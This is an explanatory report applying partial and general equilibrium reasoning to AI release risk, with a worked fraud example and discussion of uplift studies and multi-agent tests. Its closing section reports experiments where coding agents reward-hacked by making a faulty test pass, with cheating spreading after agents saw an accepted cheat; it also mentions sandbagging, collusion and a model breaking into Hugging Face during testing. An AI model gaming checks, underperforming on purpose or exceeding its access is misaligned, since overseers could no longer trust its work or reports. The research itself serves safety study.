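# Partial and General Equilibrium Reasoning in Assessing the Risks of AI Deployment

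## Risk assessment before release, and what economists mean by equilibrium

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and a few outside testers estimate how much harm people could do with it. They mostly study the model by itself, testing what it can do, how much it would help someone with a dangerous task, and how well its protections hold up under attack. Economists would call this partial equilibrium reasoning, because it changes one thing and holds the rest of the world fixed. General equilibrium reasoning also accounts for how the rest of the world responds. After a release, criminals may switch from their old tools to the new model, security teams may use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, rival companies may rush to release their next models, and users may grow careless. These responses can make the harm larger or smaller than estimated.

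### What happens before a release

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers work under safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research center GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

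Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centers on a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. A higher threshold concerns models that could replace the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

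Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, illustrates how a developer decides which thresholds a model has crossed. It covers a single model released under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Part of the evidence came from capability tests, which score the model's performance on set tasks. For several of these tests, Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. In two long exercises on acquiring a dangerous virus, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treats as notable. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

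High scores don't show how much an attacker would gain from a model, because the same person might have managed with a textbook and a search engine. Testers call this gain uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other tools available. In the cleanest kind of uplift study, researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. Expert judgment is a less rigorous substitute. Anthropic had specialists work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights on a par with a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so the rating evidently depends a good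 deal on the rater.

Testers also attack the safeguards to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic found no sign of a critically severe jailbreak in Fable 5.1. It treated the model as past the lower weapons threshold but short of the higher one, and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons low but not negligible. It released Fable to the general public with strict safeguards and let vetted individuals and organizations apply for Mythos, which had looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successor model in November.

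Crossing a threshold, then, need not stop a release, but it changes the protections the release requires. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra the same day, with stronger protections against misuse and closer monitoring. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model, and in a further post it limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

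Outside testers work under tighter limits than the companies' own staff. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Companies grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that testers therefore have to "stay on their good side". Some of the danger also arises before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test.

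Many of these safeguards work only because the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. People who use Claude or ChatGPT send requests to the company's machines, so the company can screen the traffic, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, a skilled user can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies, so a mistaken forecast is much harder to correct. How much this difference matters for safety is disputed. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay which argues that most defenses belong outside the model, suggests that open and closed release may differ little. It recommends judging either by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds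 compared with a stated baseline.

### Equilibrium, partial and general

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody has reason to change what they are doing, given what everybody else is doing. In a market, it is the price at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. If the price is higher than that, unsold stock piles up and sellers lower it; if the price is lower, stock runs out and sellers raise it. When something such as a tax or a new machine disturbs a market, economists compare the equilibrium before and after.

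Partial and general equilibrium analysis differ in how much of the world they include. The English economist Alfred Marshall made partial equilibrium a standard method with his *Principles of Economics* (1890). This method involves studying one market at a time while holding everything outside it constant. The French economist Léon Walras founded general equilibrium theory with his *Elements of Pure Economics* (1874), in which all markets form one system and their prices are determined together.

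Suppose a farmer grows 100 tonnes of wheat a year and sells it at $200 a tonne, for a revenue of $20,000. A new seed doubles the harvest. One farm is too small to affect the price, so a farmer who plants the seed alone can correctly expect $40,000. But if every farmer plants it, harvests double everywhere, people do not eat twice as much bread, and the price falls to, say, $90. People who buy bread benefit, but each farmer takes in 200 × $90 = $18,000, less than before the seed existed. Once output has doubled, any price below $100 leaves farmers with less revenue than they started with. A farmer who kept growing 100 tonnes without the seed would take in only $9,000.

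The $40,000 figure is correct for one farm but not for the seed's overall effect, because it leaves out the change in price when everybody uses the seed. A single farmer can safely ignore that change, but the company that sells the seed to everybody can't. An AI developer that releases a model to the whole public at once is in the same position as the seed company.

Strictly speaking, the wheat example is still partial equilibrium, because the price falls within a single market and Marshall's method can handle that. A general equilibrium model would also include the fields that farmers switch to barley, the price of animal feed, rents and farm wages. One of the example's two calculations holds other people's behavior fixed and the other lets it change, and this looser distinction is the one people use in arguments about AI. Not all economists consider general equilibrium the better method.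 *In Praise of Partial Equilibrium* discusses a view common among economists in Minneapolis, "General equilibrium good, partial equilibrium bad", and disputes the second half while qualifying the first.

### How the terms moved into debates about AI

These ideas spread partly through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *General equilibrium thinking* (Tadepalli, 2022), a post on the movement's online forum, defines partial equilibrium thinking as choosing the best action while holding everyone else's actions fixed, and general equilibrium thinking as choosing it on the assumption that others will revise their plans in response. One of its examples is career advice. The organization 80,000 Hours considers how many people already work in a field before recommending it, but thousands read its guides, so a recommendation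 can by itself overcrowd a field that had too few people.

These responses can increase or reduce the benefit of an intervention. Paul Farmer treated tuberculosis when treatment looked hopelessly expensive, and his work helped bring the cost down. But when a charity funds a health program, the government may cut its own contribution. Tadepalli proposed stating the direct effect and the responses separately. Suppose a dollar spent on malaria nets does X of good and leads other funders to move Z dollars from malaria to tuberculosis, where each dollar does Y. If the money that moved had been doing as much good as the new dollar, the full effect is X + Z(Y − X). Tadepalli expected Z to be very small in this case, which would make the simple estimate X nearly right. Writing out the formula lets a critic dispute Z without disputing everything else. Tadepalli granted that the method is hard to apply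 rigorously, and that the first-order effects have to be established first because they are the most certain.

David Reinstein objected in the comments that the post confused the terminology. General equilibrium has a rigorous definition in mathematical economics, and Reinstein thought that "direct" and "indirect" effects, or perhaps "indirect strategic responses", would describe what Tadepalli meant. Tadepalli answered that many economists use the phrase informally for the effects of people revising their plans, and that "indirect effects" means something else. For example, reducing malaria may make a region richer because its people can work more, an indirect effect that does not depend on anyone revising their plans in response to the donor. Reinstein replied that he has the same complaint about economists who use the term loosely. Reinstein has the better case on what the term means,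 but Tadepalli is right that the proposed replacement makes a different distinction.

Another comment, by Stefan Schubert, applies more directly to AI. People adjust to events as well as to each other's choices, so a forecast that assumes spending on a danger will continue at today's level will be wrong if an alarming incident prompts everyone to spend more. A release therefore causes only part of the difference between the world before it and the world after it.

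Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, used the phrase more broadly in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025). Dafoe argues that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts because of what economists call "general equilibrium effects". When someone pushes in one direction, the system may push back with less, equal or greater force, or sometimes amplify the push. For example, Germany and Japan were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their prewar growth paths in less than a decade. In the case of technology, Dafoe attributes the pressure to rivalry. Responding to the old saying that technology merely opens a door, he said that it is "military economic competition that forces us through". A society can decline an invention until a rival that adopted it grows strong enough to impose it.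 Japan's rulers, for instance, gave up firearms for roughly two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

This is thin evidence about AI releases. Japan is one case, which Dafoe picked because it is unusually clean, and a developer cannot use the argument to predict whether a given change will be resisted or amplified. Dafoe also concedes that the second-order effects of a technology are very hard to foresee. Still, the history makes it difficult to assume by default that nobody will react.

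Some AI researchers have arrived at a similar idea from the technical side. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticize the habit of treating the world as a fixed source of feedback for an AI system. They argue that deployment changes how people and other systems behave, so the conditions of use drift away from those of training and testing. Joel Leibo, a co-author, applied the point to society at large in the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, saying that people would keep changing their behavior even if the technology stopped improving today. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* applies the term "equilibrium" to hacking. Automating one step of an attack may lead to few extra successful attacks if, for example, fear of retaliation was what held attackers back.

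From here on, this report uses "general equilibrium" in its loose sense. A general equilibrium assessment of a release estimates its effect after attackers, defenders, competitors and users have adjusted to it. The strict sense, which is about prices, would exclude most of what matters, since an attacker who changes tools or a rival who launches earlier may not be responding to a price. The term "indirect effects" would be too broad, for the reason Tadepalli gave. "Strategic responses" would leave out cases such as a user who stops checking a chatbot's answers, because that user has adjusted without acting strategically.

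Anthropic's policy now relies partly on this kind of reasoning. In earlier versions, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The tests in its September system card still assess what one model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

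The first calculation may still be good enough. If the price of wheat had fallen only to $110, each farmer would have taken in $22,000, far less than $40,000 but still more than before. The calculation would have overstated the gain but correctly predicted that there would be one. At $90, there was no gain at all. When does holding the rest of the world fixed give the wrong verdict on an AI release?

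## The two kinds of assessment defined, with a worked example

Let H be the total harm of a given kind over a given period, such as the number of successful frauds in a month. H depends on the developer's decision, r, which equals 1 if the developer releases the model and 0 if not. It also depends on b, the behavior of everyone else, including how many attackers are active and which tools they use, how fast defenders repair weaknesses, when competitors launch their own models, and how carefully users check a chatbot's answers.

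Behavior may change because of the release. Write b(1) for what people do if the model comes out, b(0) for what they do if it doesn't, and b0 for the single pattern of behavior that an assessor assumes in both cases, usually whatever people are doing at the time of the tests. The partial effect of the release is then

H(1, b0) − H(0, b0)

and the full effect is

H(1, b(1)) − H(0, b(0)).

A partial equilibrium assessment is an estimate of the partial effect, and a general equilibrium assessment is an estimate of the full effect.

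Today's behavior, b0, can differ from b(0), the behavior that would follow if the developer did not deploy the model. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, attackers will have that capability next month whether or not the developer goes ahead, so b0 is a poor guide to b(0). Much of the dispute over baselines is about this difference. When b0 and b(0) are the same, the gap between the two assessments is H(1, b(1)) − H(1, b(0)), the change in harm that comes purely from people adjusting to the model.

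*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines counterparts to both quantities for the general study of cause and effect. Its "natural direct effect" equals the partial effect when b0 matches b(0), and its "total effect" equals the full effect. In one example, a firm is deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm needs the natural direct effect, because a competitor who doesn't know about the decision can't react to it. An AI developer can't conceal a public model release, so in that case the natural direct effect describes a situation that will not last.

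Pearl also imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is calculated with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would without the drug. Yet the patient recovers when given the drug. A model could be dangerous in the same way if it helps only people who own equipment that nobody buys until the model exists.

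### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 1,000 attackers each attempt one fraud a month. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time, or 10% of the time with help from an AI model. A developer releases a new model and 400 of the attackers use it.

If nobody had AI before the release, there were 1,000 × 5% = 50 successful frauds a month. After the release, there are 400 × 10% = 40 from the attackers with AI and 600 × 5% = 30 from the others. The total is 70, an increase of 20.

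But suppose 300 of the 400 were already using a rival model that was just as good. Then the starting point was 300 × 10% + 700 × 5% = 65, and the release adds only 5. An assessor who still reported 20 would have calculated what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, in which the analyst chooses the surroundings (here, a world without AI) instead of using the actual ones. Uplift studies that compare a model with textbooks and a search engine can produce such figures once other models are widely used.

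Strictly speaking, an attacker who adopts the new model has already changed behavior. But a model that nobody uses does no damage, so even a partial assessment has to assume some adoption. In the example, adoption by existing attackers counts as part of the release, and everything after that counts as a response.

Easier fraud may attract more people to it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) contains a simple model in which attackers go ahead only if their expected payoff is positive. If a successful fraud brings in $1,000 and an attempt costs $60 in time and expenses, a 5% chance of success is worth $50 and the attempt doesn't pay. A 10% chance is worth $100, and it does. Suppose the release draws in 10% more attackers, who use AI in the same proportion as the rest. Successes rise to 77, which is 12 more than without the release. (If all the newcomers used the model,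 the figure would be 80.)

Finally, suppose banks use the model to detect fraud and cut every success rate by a third. The 77 successes fall to 51.3, and the release now prevents 13.7 frauds a month.

| What the calculation includes | Frauds without the release | Frauds with the release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 attackers adopt the model; nobody had AI before | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| 300 of them already used a rival model | 65 | 70 | +5 |
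| Easier fraud attracts 10% more attackers | 65 | 77 | +12 |
| Banks cut all success rates by a third | 65 | 51.3 | −13.7 |

The favorable result in the bottom row depends heavily on the banks. They have to cut fraud success rates by about 16% just to cancel the other effects, and that improvement has to come from this release. If the rival's model would have let them make the same cut, the cut belongs in both columns. Frauds would then have fallen to 43.3 without the release, and the release raises them by 8, to 51.3.

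### Small changes, and how responses combine

A developer can also widen access by degrees. If r is the share of the public that can use the model, the chain rule from calculus splits the effect of a slight increase into parts:

dH/dr = ∂H/∂r + Σ (∂H/∂b_j)(db_j/dr)

The left side is the full change in harm as access widens. The term ∂H/∂r is the partial effect of a small increase in access, with everyone else's behavior held fixed. The sum Σ adds one product for each kind of behavior b_j, such as the number of attackers or the speed of repairs. In each product, db_j/dr is how much wider access changes that behavior, and ∂H/∂b_j is how much harm changes when the behavior does. In the fraud example, after the release and before the banks act, each attacker commits an average of 0.07 successful frauds a month. The release attracts 100 more attackers, so this response adds 100 × 0.07 = 7 successful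 frauds a month. An assessor can ignore any response for which either factor is close to zero, including a large change in behavior that barely affects the harm.

Economists use the same split for markets. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) studied experiments in which participants affect one another only through prices. Their direct effect is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people at fixed prices. Their indirect effect is how far the treatment moves prices, multiplied by how strongly outcomes depend on prices. They caution that the sum of the two only approximates the effect of treating everybody instead of nobody. That caution applies to a public launch, which takes a model from a handful of testers to millions of people. The chain rule helps identify what to estimate, but the answer has to come from comparing the whole situation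 with and without the launch.

One reason is that responses interact, so the number of frauds that new attackers add depends on what the banks have already done. In the table, the arrival of new attackers adds 7 frauds a month. If the banks had improved their defenses before the new attackers arrived, they would have raised successful frauds from 46.7 to 51.3 a month, an increase of only 4.7.

People also respond to each other's responses. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI. In the model, more spending by the defender raises the attacker's return on AI, because the attacker then has more defenses to wear down. The fraud example stops after one round of responses, with the banks' one-third reduction intact. In a further round, attackers might work on ways past the new filters, which would shrink the saving of 13.7.

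There may also be more than one settled outcome. Trivedi and colleagues point out that most coordination problems have several stable solutions, some much worse than others, and that the timing and scale of a deployment may determine which one people end up in. b(1) then has several possible values, so the full effect is a range.

### No built-in direction

Adding one response raised the estimate from +5 to +12, and adding another lowered it to −13.7. The definitions don't favor either direction. This is easy to forget because people tend to invoke equilibrium effects to support a particular conclusion, for example that a release is harmless because others would provide the same thing, or that it is reckless because it will speed up a race.

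Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics*, warns that estimates from small groups can be misleading when applied to large policies, because the wider response can offset or reverse the effect. When large school-building programs in the Palestinian territories produced many more educated workers, the extra pay those workers earned for their skills fell sharply, as supply and demand would suggest. In the United States, the supply of college graduates grew rapidly from the late 1960s, but their pay advantage rose from the late 1970s. Acemoglu attributes this rise to companies developing technology suited to the skilled workers who had become plentiful. An economist who held technology fixed would have predicted a fall in the pay advantage.

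*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports a similar result for AI releases. It models them as a game between an attacker and a defender, with capability estimates from a panel of language models. As the model that both sides share advances from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare, which includes all its gains and losses, improves slightly from −13.79 to −13.22. Counting only attacks would suggest that things were getting worse. Because these results come from a game with rough inputs, they show that the two measures can diverge but provide little evidence of how often they do.

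A release can matter even when nobody uses the model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) covers simulated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, in which two parties choose language models to act for them and a regulator sets the market's rules. Sometimes a newly released model leads the regulator to choose different rules, under which neither party uses the new model but one gains and the other loses. The paper calls this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Even a thorough test of the unused model would put its effect at zero.

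The direction can also differ between kinds of harm from a single release. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that one system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. An assessor who has worked out the responses to fraud therefore can't assume the direction is the same for biological weapons.

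### Adding time

The table shows the eventual outcome but not how long it takes to reach. Suppose the new attackers arrive immediately but the banks need six months to put their defenses in place. There are 12 extra frauds a month during that time, or 72 altogether. After that, the release prevents 13.7 a month, so it takes a little over five more months to offset the 72, and the release breaks even after about eleven months. It causes 72 extra frauds over the first six months but prevents a net total of about 174 over two years.

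Developers often replace a model in less than eleven months. If attackers switch to a newer model before the break-even point, the saving continues only as long as the banks' defenses still work against that model.

Losses also count for more when they come early or can't be undone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model by adding up benefits and harms over time, with a discount rate that gives less weight to later ones. Discounting would push the break-even point in the fraud example past eleven months, because the damage comes first. The paper also includes a separate one-time term for losses that persist or can't be undone, such as the spread of copies of an open-weight model. Later benefits can't undo deaths either, unlike fraud losses that a bank can refund.

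In Commey's model, the contribution of a release also fades as people find substitutes. If a released AI model gives a group an advantage q, and the group would otherwise obtain something equivalent at a rate λ per year, the release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t. Commey assumes, for illustration, that well-resourced attackers would find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. After a year, the release would still add 39% of its original advantage for those attackers, 50% for the defenders, and nearly all of it for amateurs with no other way to get such a model. Commey also treats each group's search for substitutes as independent of the others', so even this model holds some behavior fixed.

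People can react to a change before it happens. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws, and an attacker who expects the bank to repair them hurries to strike first. If fraudsters behave like that, there would be more than 12 extra frauds a month during the six months before the banks are ready.

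### Similar pairs of terms

The distinction between direct and indirect effects overlaps with the one between partial and full effects, but the two are not the same. As the malaria example showed, an indirect effect can occur without anyone adjusting, so a partial assessment can include some indirect effects, such as deaths when an attack on a hospital's computers delays operations. Regulators also use the words to distinguish who pays. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) notes in its guidelines for economic analysis that "direct cost" sometimes means what a regulated company spends to comply, while "indirect cost" means the costs that fall on related markets, consumers or government.

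The 
distinction between the short run and the long run is also separate from the one between partial and general assessment. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 increase in tuition subsidies across the United States. With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, attendance rose by only 0.46% in the long run, because the growing number of graduates reduced the financial benefit of a degree. The short-run effect was also very small if the simulated students foresaw the change in wages, but it was close to the partial estimate if they assumed that wages would stay the same. How quickly the full effect appears therefore depends on how much people anticipate.

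Absolute risk is all the harm that occurs with the model in the world, or 70 frauds a month in the second row of the table. Marginal risk is the harm that the release adds, which is 5 of those frauds. The +12 and −13.7 are also marginal figures. An assessor can measure marginal risk and still ignore every response to the release.

Systemic risk usually means the danger that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. If every bank buys the same fraud filter, one trick can get past all of them, even if nobody changes behavior after the release. Banks and attackers can also adjust to a model for years without any general breakdown. But sometimes the adjustments cause the failure. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when competing AI booking systems reserve tables that their users may not want, and restaurants' systems overbook in response. Although every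 system does what its designers intended, hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty.

### When the two assessments agree

The partial estimate is right if the responses are absent, too weak to matter or too late for the period under study. A small actor often meets this condition. The single farmer with better seed was right to ignore any effect on the price of wheat, and a developer whose model has few users, or is barely better than what people already have, may be right to ignore how attackers and competitors react. EPA takes a similar approach to estimating the cost of regulations. If companies' output will hardly change, adding up what they spend on compliance gives a reasonable estimate. If one market or a few will respond noticeably, EPA's analysts use a partial equilibrium approach, and if the effects spread across the economy, they need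 a general equilibrium approach. EPA uses "partial equilibrium" in a strict sense that includes the response of the regulated market.

The stronger the reaction, the larger the error from ignoring it, as an example from machine learning shows. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For instance, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In the paper's simplest example, the best setting for a predictor is μ if outcomes ignore the prediction and μ/(1 − 2ε) if they respond to it with strength ε. If μ is 0.2, someone who ignores the response will choose 0.2, but the best setting is 0.22 when the response is weak (ε = 0.05) and 0.33 when it is strong (ε = 0.2).

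If no rival model exists, an assessor is right to compare the new model with textbooks and search engines, and blocking the model would not send attackers to another one. The assessment can still be wrong, though, because new attackers may enter and banks may improve their defenses. In the fraud example without a rival, the increase of 20 rises to 27 with the new attackers, then falls to 1.3 once the banks have improved their defenses.

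People need time to adjust, so an assessor who wants to know what will happen in the first two weeks can reasonably use the partial estimate, as long as nobody saw the release coming and prepared for it. The two assessments can also agree by luck. If the banks cut success rates by only 9%, they would almost exactly offset the 10% increase in attackers, and the partial estimate of +5 would be about right even though it ignores both changes.

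Even when none of these conditions holds, assessors need the partial estimate. EPA expects its analysts to calculate compliance costs whichever approach they take, because the broader models use those costs as inputs. Likewise, every row of the fraud table depends on the rise in an attacker's success rate from 5% to 10%, and assessors find such a number by testing the model.

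## What testing a model in isolation shows and what it misses

Critics say that testing a model by itself leaves out too much, but they point to different omissions. Some want to test the whole product that people use, others want to test several AI systems together, and others ask how people will change their behavior after the release. Only the last concern requires general equilibrium reasoning.

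### What isolated tests do well

Tests of a model in isolation are easy to repeat. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to run more experiments on people, but grants that standard tests are fast, reproducible and increasingly uniform. A developer can put the same virology questions to this year's model and last year's and compare the scores. A release can't be repeated in this way, because it happens only once and while much else is changing. The tests also produce results while the developer can still add safeguards or cancel the launch, neither of which is possible after an open-weight model is released.

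When only one model is involved, a bad result is also easy to attribute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Investigators can use records to trace a single agent's outcome to its cause, but with several agents they may have to reconstruct a long chain of actions, and some failures have no single point of origin. Clear attribution also suits a developer that feels morally responsible for its own product, whatever others do.

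Testing a model in isolation can also help estimate the most a misuser could get out of it. If skilled testers with good tools, plenty of time and no safeguards can't get the model to complete a task, a criminal with the same model will probably fail too. This holds only if the testers try at least as hard as the criminal would. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers therefore requires signatories to match the capabilities of potential misusers when they test, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories might give the model extra tools, more computing time or further training.

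The limit on what one attacker can do with a model is unreliable if the model deliberately underperforms during testing, a possibility that Vaccaro and colleagues raise. The limit also applies only to the model tested. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that individually safe models can be harmful in combination. Total harm also depends on how many attackers there are, so a limit for one attacker is not a limit on total harm.

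### From the model to the product

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may read like an ordinary note about an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is in a linked web page or attachment that the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

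A test showing that a model writes persuasive emails reveals little about how many people will lose money, because that also depends on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to their blanket statement, arguing that some protections work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes care.

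The phishing argument is a strong objection to relying on refusals alone to make a model safe, but a weaker one to testing what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want such tests to continue, to give defenders early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would put outsiders in charge of the tests, because a developer that built the most powerful attack tool it could might discover a danger it had no way to fix.

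Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference between a model and a product. A test without safeguards gives the same result for both, but Anthropic has to assess them separately because their safeguards and users differ.

A product usually has more parts than a model and its safeguards, and several companies may run them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response suited to a crisis. The result is a formal report about a passing moment of stress. A test of the language model would miss the problem, because the model responded sensibly to the input it received. A test of the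 finished chatbot might catch the problem but not show which component to fix. Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such failures happen. They want tests of whole systems to complement tests of models.

The same answer can also be safe for one user and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another language model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when the judge knew nothing about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it knew that the user was highly vulnerable, for example poor, isolated and chronically ill. Adding up to five personal details to the user's question did not fully close the gap. The researchers had not formally checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy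 than its size.

Uplift studies bring in the user more directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it)

In the fraud example, U is 10% / 5% = 2. If people can do the task only with AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributes anything. If the model succeeded 12% of the time by itself, fraudsters would do better to let it work without them.

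These studies are difficult to run. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that predict performance on harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, such as a fivefold gain. A large study can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using data from older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and use human trials for spot checks. This approach is meant to replace isolated tests as the main measure, but it would still depend on them for the benchmark scores.

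Even a perfect uplift study would hold most of the world fixed. U equals 2 in every row of the fraud table, although the effect of the release ranges from 20 extra frauds a month to 13.7 fewer. Participants in a trial may learn to use the model well, but the researchers chose them and gave them the task. The trial can't show how many people would have attempted the fraud on their own, or how the banks would have responded.

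### From the product to interacting systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation", although the systems will soon interact. Small errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound across many, and agents trained similarly may fail together or collude. Testers usually imagine a malicious human user rather than another AI agent exploiting the one they are testing.

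In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson found almost no tests of interacting agents in the reports that companies publish with their models. One obstacle to such tests, according to Hammond and colleagues, is that rival developers may have to test their agents together, which could expose commercial secrets.

The most detailed evidence on what isolated tests miss concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system cheats to pass an automated check instead of doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, preregistered each experiment, recording its design and planned analysis before it began.

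Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

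In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The record usually labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, even by cheating, and "rejected" if it failed. The main results, all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were as follows.

| Situation of the agent | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
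| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |

Some agents cheated without having seen others do it. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents worked alone with that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the sentence was left out. A test of a single agent could have revealed this problem if the tester had used the team's instructions.

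Testing an agent on its own could not have revealed the jump to 94%, because the jump was caused by seeing another agent's cheat accepted. A tester also can't infer the jump from how often the agent cheats by itself. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17% when the record contained no accepted cheat, but after a single accepted cheat the rates were 86% and 58%. A developer who used the first two rates to choose the safer model for a team would have wrongly chosen GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

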